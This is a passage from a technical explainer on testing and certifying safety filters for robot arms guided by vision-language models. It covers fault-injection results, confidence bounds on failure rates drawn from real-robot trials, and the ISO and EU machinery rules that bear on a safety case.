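| Delete the laptop's constraint | Detect the danger through the monitor, or obey a fixed rule that covers it |
| Delay the constraint by 1, 2 or 4 seconds | Leave the new region without spilling |
| Shift the region by 2, 5 or 10 cm | Stay clear of the real laptop if the shift is within the calibrated margin |
| Attach the rule to the book | Raise an alarm before the cup reaches the laptop |
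| Remove the constraint during the motion | Keep the region in memory |
| Forbid the space behind the arm | Keep its distance from people, even if it must enter that space |

Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Model Already Knows*, found that a filter using outdated obstacle positions prevented few collisions. They added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO and gave one filter the obstacle's true position at the start but no updates. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the arm collided in 71% of episodes with this filter, compared with 76% without a filter. Their own filter, which updated positions at every step, reduced this to 27%. With stationary obstacles, the filter without updates had fewer collisions than theirs in seven of eight comparisons, so a static test would have favoured the filter that did worse when obstacles moved.

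A filter that tolerates one fault may cope badly with another. *Adversarial Stress Testing of SPARK Humanoid Safety Filters* (2026) compares several filters on a simulated humanoid. A filter based on potential fields, which push the robot away from obstacles, had the fewest collisions when obstacle updates were delayed but became much less safe when the measured distances were noisy.

Tests should include constant errors as well as random ones. In the battery study, random errors in the terminals' positions can make a gap look larger or smaller, whereas underestimating the held object's size makes every gap look too large.

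Fault injection can also help estimate the rate of rare harms. Suppose the VLM misses the laptop in 2% of tasks, and the cup passes over the keyboard in 30 of 100 runs with the constraint deleted. Misses then cause a violation in about 0.6% of tasks. This estimate assumes that real misses occur in scenes similar to those tested. If the VLM mainly misses laptops on crowded tables, where the arm has less room, the real rate could be higher. The team should therefore also delete constraints in scenes where the model has failed.

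Testing faults one at a time is not enough, because some are worse in combination. A full cup or a late constraint may be harmless alone, but together they may force the arm to either spill the drink or cross the laptop.

### Tests on real robots

In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a filter based on AEGIS on a real Franka arm. The arm had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer, with an obstacle in its direct path. They ran each combination of task, policy and training data 20 times.

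With ordinary training data, π0.5 collided in every unfiltered run and in no filtered run, but the filter lowered the success rate from 30% to 5% on the sponge task and from 45% to 5% on the drawer task. Training on the same number of demonstrations with varied paths raised the filtered success rate to between 65% and 90%, depending on the task and the type of variation. The filter was still necessary, because without it the policies trained on varied paths collided in 20 to 35% of sponge runs with familiar obstacle layouts and in 50 to 65% with unfamiliar ones.

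A filter that works with one policy can make another policy nearly useless, so the team has to repeat the test after retraining.

*HazardArena* (2026) tests a policy on semantic hazards with a real arm, but without a safety filter. The tasks included inserting an object into an electrical outlet and mixing cleaning products. A policy trained only on safe tasks completed 39.6% of the hazardous ones, and training it to refuse reduced this to 0.4%. *HazardArena* cautions that a low completion rate doesn't prove refusal, because the arm may have tried the task and failed. Evaluators should therefore count attempts as well as completions.

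The hardware tests of AEGIS in *VLSA* and of Wilkinson and colleagues' filter are demonstrations, reported without trial counts. In Wilkinson and colleagues' test, a person and a ball repeatedly entered the workspace while the robot arm moved a banana to a bowl. Such demonstrations show that a system can run in real time, but not how often it fails.

Where the numbers of failures and trials are available, we can use them to bound the true failure rate, as we did for missed hazards. The table gives one-sided 95% confidence limits, calculated with the exact Clopper-Pearson method.

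| Test on a real robot | Failures | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, one task, policy and type of training data | 0 of 20 | 14% |
| The same filter, all 12 combinations with familiar layouts | 0 of 240 | 1.2% |
| Brunke and colleagues, judged by the system's own constraints | 0 of 40 | 7.2% |
| CORE on a four-legged robot | 4 of 30 | 28% |
| *HazardArena*, after refusal training | 2 of 500 | 1.3% |

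These limits assume independent trials, so the protocol in *CORE-RL* (2026), which is unrelated to CORE, draws a new starting state for each one. Trials in real tests are often not fully independent. The 240 runs covered only two tasks, so the 1.2% limit is weak evidence about a third. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) similarly notes that support for a claim that a robot can handle new objects depends on the number of objects tested, not the number of runs. If a filter protects ten different laptops in 20 runs each, it could still fail on up to 26% of laptop models.

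Measuring the loss of task success also takes many trials. According to *Physical AI*, distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 independent trials per policy. A team with less robot time can still detect a drop as large as the one from 45% to 5%.

### What a safety case must show

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The applicable rules depend on where the robot works.

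The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots, has more explicit requirements for functional safety, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Functional safety concerns whether a protective function, such as stopping near a person, still works when something fails. The Robot Report says the new edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, the source of the separation rule for collaborative robots. Part 1 of the standard excludes some uses, including service robots and consumer products that the public can access, according to Genorma's *ISO 10218-1:2025* (2025).

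An arm that serves drinks in a home or hotel therefore needs a different standard, ISO 13482. It covers personal and commercial service robots, including their physical contact with people. In June 2026, ISO listed the second edition, meant to replace the 2014 edition, as a final draft awaiting approval. Developers should check the new edition's status before they choose their tests.

In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026 but did not change that date, according to Intertek's *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the amendment makes the Machinery Regulation, rather than the AI Act, the main technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

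Under the new text reproduced in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy, logging and incident reporting. Until dedicated machinery standards exist, a manufacturer can use the AI Act's harmonised standards to show conformity. Where no harmonised standards exist yet, Taylor Wessing (2026) advises basing the risk assessment on current technical standards and taking the state of science into account.

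The amendment expressly covers AI systems that are safety components, so EU law does not limit a VLM to an advisory role. The manufacturer would still have to show that the VLM is reliable enough. Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that high-risk machinery may need an outside assessment, while manufacturers can assess lower-risk machinery themselves. A team that wants a VLM to perform a safety function should settle the system's classification with an assessment body before building it.

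It would be hard to show that a VLM fails to stop the arm in at most 1 of 100,000 dangerous approaches, because a team would need about 300,000 independent approaches without a failure. In Cui and colleagues' tests, even the best recent models omitted a few percent of precautions. For now, adding a VLM to a certified protective function makes more sense than replacing that function with a VLM.

For the cup-carrying arm, the safety case would have to show that the certified function keeps people safe when the VLM is disconnected, late or wrong, including when a false constraint from the VLM blocks the arm's retreat. The team would then report how much the VLM reduces the remaining risk, such as damage to laptops, with confidence limits and the test conditions.

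The robot may rely on the VLM alone to recognise some serious hazards, for example to tell boiling water from cold. If the team can't show that the VLM does this reliably enough, they should restrict the robot's use, such as by allowing only cups with locked lids. The safety case should name the exact versions of the VLM, prompt, policy and filter, and require new tests when any of them changes.
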